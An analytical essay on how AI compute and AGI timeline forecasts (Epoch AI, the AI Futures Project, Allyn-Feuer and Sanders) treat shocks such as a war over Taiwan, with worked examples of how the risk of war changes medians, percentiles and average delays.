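Most well-known projections of AI compute are conditional, though they don't always state the condition. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) starts from past trends and assumes growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it shouldn't. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025. Its summary lists the most credible reasons for a departure from trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. The summary doesn't mention a blockade, which would cause a chip shortage, and it gives no probabilities for the reasons it lists.

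Europe 2031 is more cautious about growth. It expects the yearly increase in the world's AI compute, measured by electrical power, to fall from about 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031, when the total would reach 370 gigawatts. The slowdown comes mainly because ASML cannot build extreme ultraviolet machines fast enough. As a check, it calculates that the roughly 700 machines existing by then could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts, or about half as much if half their capacity went to AI. It also considers limits on memory and packaging, but it leaves out a war or a blockade, which would do more damage than these ordinary shortages.

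The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, using compute as one input. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 without stating any condition about shocks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would now be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that they had been unclear before. Their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. In late November this was still the group's latest timelines update.

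The new wording is an improvement, but it is ambiguous about war. The example in the August update is a government that intervenes to slow AI down. If missiles destroyed TSMC's factories, progress could be slow even with developers going as fast as was technically feasible. A condition such as "no long interruption of Taiwan's chip exports" would make the forecast's assumption clear.

The three forecasters say that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to allow for various degrees of slowdown. That is a good reason to leave out policy changes, because officials want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but a weaker reason to leave out war, which very few readers of the forecast can start or prevent.

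### Letting past errors stand for future shocks

Farmer and Lafond's error formula is the most careful version of the second approach, since it bases the width of the band on thousands of past forecasts. AI forecasters make a similar allowance by judgment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland lengthens his timelines to allow for unknown mistakes in the group's model. He had done the same with an earlier model, choosing 2030 over its median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent, partly because of "unknown unknowns".

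Unlike a list of shocks, these adjustments allow for causes that nobody has thought of. But past errors are a good guide to future ones only if the industry being forecast is about as fragile as the industries those errors came from. The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than the supply of beer or most other products in Farmer and Lafond's data.

Suppose ten countries each make a tenth of some product, and each has a 3 per cent chance every year of losing its whole output for that year. If the losses are independent, the industry loses 3 per cent of its output in an average year, and the chance that it loses half or more is about five in a million. If one country instead makes nine tenths of the product, with the same 3 per cent risk everywhere, the average loss is still 3 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 3 per cent. A forecaster who had learned only from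 the ten-country industry would get the average right but would think a loss of that size practically impossible.

### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most complete attempt to give shocks their own probabilities. It defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the probability of such AI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent.

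They split the event into ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. They also do the same for 2100.

| Steps | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, cost, robots, and production of chips and power | 1.1% | 57% |
| No derailment by regulation or by AI itself | 63% | 86% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
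| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The figure for war combines a 40 per cent chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30 per cent chance of derailment by war, and so a 70 per cent chance of avoiding it.

Most of the 40 per cent comes from Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts that implied a 36 to 71 per cent chance of a conflict there over fifteen years. The upper figure is hard to defend because it uses the share of international relations experts who predicted an attack within a year, about 8 per cent, as the yearly probability of one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, at perhaps 30 per cent for Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war, then raised the total because they expected progress towards AGI to make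 rival powers more likely to attack. The two risks combine to between 30 and 40 per cent, depending on how far they overlap, so the allowance for AI adds at most ten percentage points.

They put the chance of derailment at 5 per cent for a natural pandemic and another 5 per cent for an engineered one. The second figure is higher than the 3 per cent they give in their summary for an engineered pandemic that kills about 1 per cent of humanity, because they expect AI to make such pandemics easier to cause. They count the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years of US history that clearly slowed technology. US patent applications fell by over 40 per cent during it and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such depression in 200 years suggests a 10 per cent chance in twenty years, and they assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline.

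Together, the estimates for war, pandemics and depressions leave a 60 per cent chance of no derailment. By 2100 that chance is 84 per cent, because although more could go wrong over the longer period, there would also be time to recover. The estimates therefore describe the chance of missing a particular deadline, not the length of the delay, which a compute forecast needs.

### Does multiplying exaggerate the risk?

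Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps will almost always give a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede. They cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the race as six stages with even odds in each. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably a strong one, so his chance in the sixth should be well above half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and they cite the 41 per cent for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number.

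For the three shocks, the mistake could not be large. If no two of war, pandemics and depressions ever derailed AGI in the same future, the chance of escaping all three would be 55 per cent. If pandemics and depressions derailed AGI only in futures where war also did, the chance would be 70 per cent. Provided the separate estimates are right, the chance must lie in that range, however the shocks are linked.

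Removing all the shocks would raise the final figure only from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, so they are not the reason it is so low. A reader who rejects the paper's conclusion because they find it too pessimistic about software or costs can still accept its treatment of war.

### Whether other factories could fill the gap

The 75 per cent chance that a war would delay AGI past 2042 depends partly on whether other chip makers could replace TSMC. Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 gaming processors, so Nvidia would have another supplier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect production to move slowly to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. Those factories would have no spare capacity, and engineers would have to adapt each chip to a new process.

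*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is right to expect a delay of years, because losing the Taiwanese factories would set back growth in compute by something like one and a half to four years. A commenter on the paper argues that 2022 estimates of the damage are out of date, since the United States has worked to make its supply safer and the Arizona plant is running, but that plant is still far too small to replace Taiwan.

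It is less clear that a delay of years would push transformative AGI past the deadline in 75 per cent of cases. If, without a war, it were equally likely to arrive in each of the five years from 2038 to 2042, a delay of two to four years would push it past 2042 in 40 to 80 per cent of cases. If it were equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years from 2033, the range would be 20 to 40 per cent. The paper's figure therefore requires either a late arrival, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do expect, or a longer delay, such as a nuclear war might cause. Replacing their 75 per cent with 50 would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70 to 80 per cent, and by any of the three shocks from 60 to 68 per cent.

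### What has changed since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially reduce the derailment estimates. That advice is important because AI has advanced quickly since 2023.

In their most pessimistic step, they gave a 16 per cent chance that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take 100,000 to a million H100s, and allowed that AI might need far less or far more. The models that programmers now use need only a tiny fraction of those chips for each user. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that AI has roughly doubled the speed of software engineers at the companies that develop it, though he thinks the true gain could be as low as 4 per cent. This suggests that the 16 per cent was too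 low, but it doesn't show by how much, since programming is only one kind of work and the paper also requires cheap and capable robots.

The shocks matter more when the other steps are more likely, because they remove 40 per cent of the remaining probability. In the original calculation, that reduction was a fraction of a percentage point. For someone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 would be 80 per cent likely without the shocks, it would be 32 points.

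However, that person should not simply copy the 40 per cent for war, which looks alarming mainly because it covers the two decades to 2043. Spread evenly over that period, it amounts to about 2.5 per cent a year, or 12 per cent over five years. The annual figure is slightly below the range that seems reasonable for an invasion of Taiwan in the next few years.

### What Sosis asks of forecasters

In *Taiwan war timelines*, Baram Sosis does not object to models that leave out shocks, but he asks forecasters to say so clearly and ideally to estimate how likely the shocks are if the chance is significant. He would also like separate forecasts of how AI would progress during a war. He found no mention of a conflict in the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are supposed to include what its model leaves out.

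Kokotajlo replied that the essay made his timelines look longer than they were, and Sosis corrected the passage. The correction hardly affects the proposal. Another commenter pointed out that, at the time, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland put the chance of an automated coder before 2028 above 27 per cent. A war in 2027 would therefore have come before the automated coder in most of the futures they considered. The August update partly meets the first request, but it gives no probability for a war.

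There are three serious arguments against doing what Sosis asks. The first is that past trends already include shocks, so a forecaster who subtracts something for future shocks counts them twice. This is true of the memory shortage, the changes in export controls and the closure of Hormuz, which recent compute growth already reflects.

The argument fails for an event that is missing from the record, such as a long blockade of Taiwan. It also applies only weakly to error bands drawn from data on other technologies. Some of those data may cover wars and embargoes, but few of the industries would have lost most of their output to a single war or embargo. The forecaster should check whether the data contain an event of the same kind and roughly the same size, and leave the trend unadjusted if they do.

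A forecast that includes a war over Taiwan need not include every other possible disaster, such as a solar storm, a coup or a volcanic eruption, because most would add little to the average delay. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance each year has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening within five years, so if it delayed compute by two years, it would add about four days to the average. A severe pandemic, at 1 per cent a year and with an assumed delay of six months, would add nine days. A war that delayed compute by two years, at 3 per cent a year, would add more than three months.

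Forecasters can also shorten the list by grouping shocks according to what stops working. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name more than a dozen ways in which an invasion, or even the threat of one, could reduce the supply of TSMC's chips to Western AI developers. A forecaster doesn't need a probability for each, because one estimate for a long loss of Taiwanese output covers nearly all of them, as well as a blockade. A small allowance can cover everything else.

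The third objection is false precision. Nobody knows whether the chance of a war is 8 or 25 per cent, and a published figure may look more scientific than it is. How much this matters depends on how the figure affects the forecast.

### A two-year delay with a probability of 14 per cent

If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, it would reach 243 times its starting level after five years. A war during that time that delayed growth by two years would leave the stock at only 27 times its starting level, which it would otherwise have reached after three years. If the chance of such a war were 3 per cent a year, the chance over five years would be 14 per cent.

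With these two outcomes and no other uncertainty, the usual summaries give very different impressions:

- The median is 243 with or without the risk of war, because the stock reaches 243 in 86 per cent of cases.
- The tenth percentile, the level that the stock has a 10 per cent chance of not exceeding, falls from 243 to 27. That is a ninefold drop.
- The average delay is 14 per cent of two years, or 0.28 years.
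- The average stock is 213, about 12 per cent below trend.

A forecaster who publishes only a median could thus ignore the war without changing a digit. One who publishes a range could not.

The ninefold drop comes partly from the simple set-up. If the chance of war were 9 per cent instead of 14, the tenth percentile would not move. Real forecasts also have ordinary errors, which smooth out such jumps. The next table includes these errors, using Farmer and Lafond's formula with yearly noise of 0.25 and a growth rate estimated from five yearly changes.

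| Chance of a two-year delay | Median stock after five years | Tenth percentile | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 88 | 0 |
| 5% | 231 | 70 | 0.10 years |
| 14% | 207 | 37 | 0.28 years |
| 30% | 157 | 19 | 0.60 years |

At 14 per cent, the median now falls by 15 per cent, which is less than two months of growth. The tenth percentile falls by a factor of 2.4 rather than nine, because ordinary bad luck had already lowered it. The chance that the stock ends at 27 or less rises from 0.3 to 7 per cent.

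The table also answers most of the complaint about false precision. The difference between 5 and 30 per cent matters for the bottom of the range, so a forecaster should give a range of probabilities and show what each implies. Leaving the war out means assuming a probability of zero, as in the top row, which is harder to defend than any of the other three. If the forecaster publishes the trend, the probability and the size of the delay separately, readers who disagree with one of them can replace it and redo the calculation.

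The example also assumes that the war comes early enough for the full two-year delay to build up within five years. A war in the fifth year would cause less than one year of delay by the end of the period, so the true average delay would be somewhat below 0.28 years. The example further assumes that compute would otherwise keep tripling each year, and the same delay removes less compute when growth is slower. A two-year delay reduces compute by a factor of nine when compute triples each year, but by a factor of 6.25 when it grows 2.5 times a year. At the 1.25 times that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, the factor would be only 1.6. Someone who expects scarce machines to slow the industry anyway should therefore subtract less for a war than someone who expects tripling to continue.

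### Who needs which number

An official preparing rules for very capable AI mainly needs the forecast without shocks, because it shows how soon the rules might have to be ready. Planning for the average delay would leave the official about three months late in the 86 per cent of cases without a war. The AI Futures Project's condition therefore makes sense for this purpose.

A government deciding whether to pay for spare packaging plants needs both the probability of a war and the length of the delay it would cause. If the plants would shorten the delay from two years to one, they would save 0.14 years of growth on average, which the government could compare with their cost. If it used a forecast that assumes peace, it would calculate no benefit from the plants.

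Lenders and electricity companies care about the bottom of the range. A utility that builds a power station for data centres has to repay its loans even if the chips don't arrive, so it should look at the tenth percentile or lower. The average would be misleading, since neither outcome in the simple example produces a stock of 213. An AI company that orders chips years ahead can use the trend for its normal plans, but it should also know how long it could operate with few new chips.

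Some planners hardly need shock probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible futures for policymakers, in which AI progress slows, continues or speeds up, and treats cooperation and conflict between countries as one of the uncertainties. A planner who wants a policy that works in all five has to know what each would look like, but can work out the exact odds later.

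A forecast of when an event will happen needs to account for possible shocks. If the question is when the world will have a billion H100-equivalents, a delay counts the same whether a war, a recession or a lack of electricity causes it. A forecaster who assumes peace without saying so is instead predicting when the world would reach that number if there were no war.
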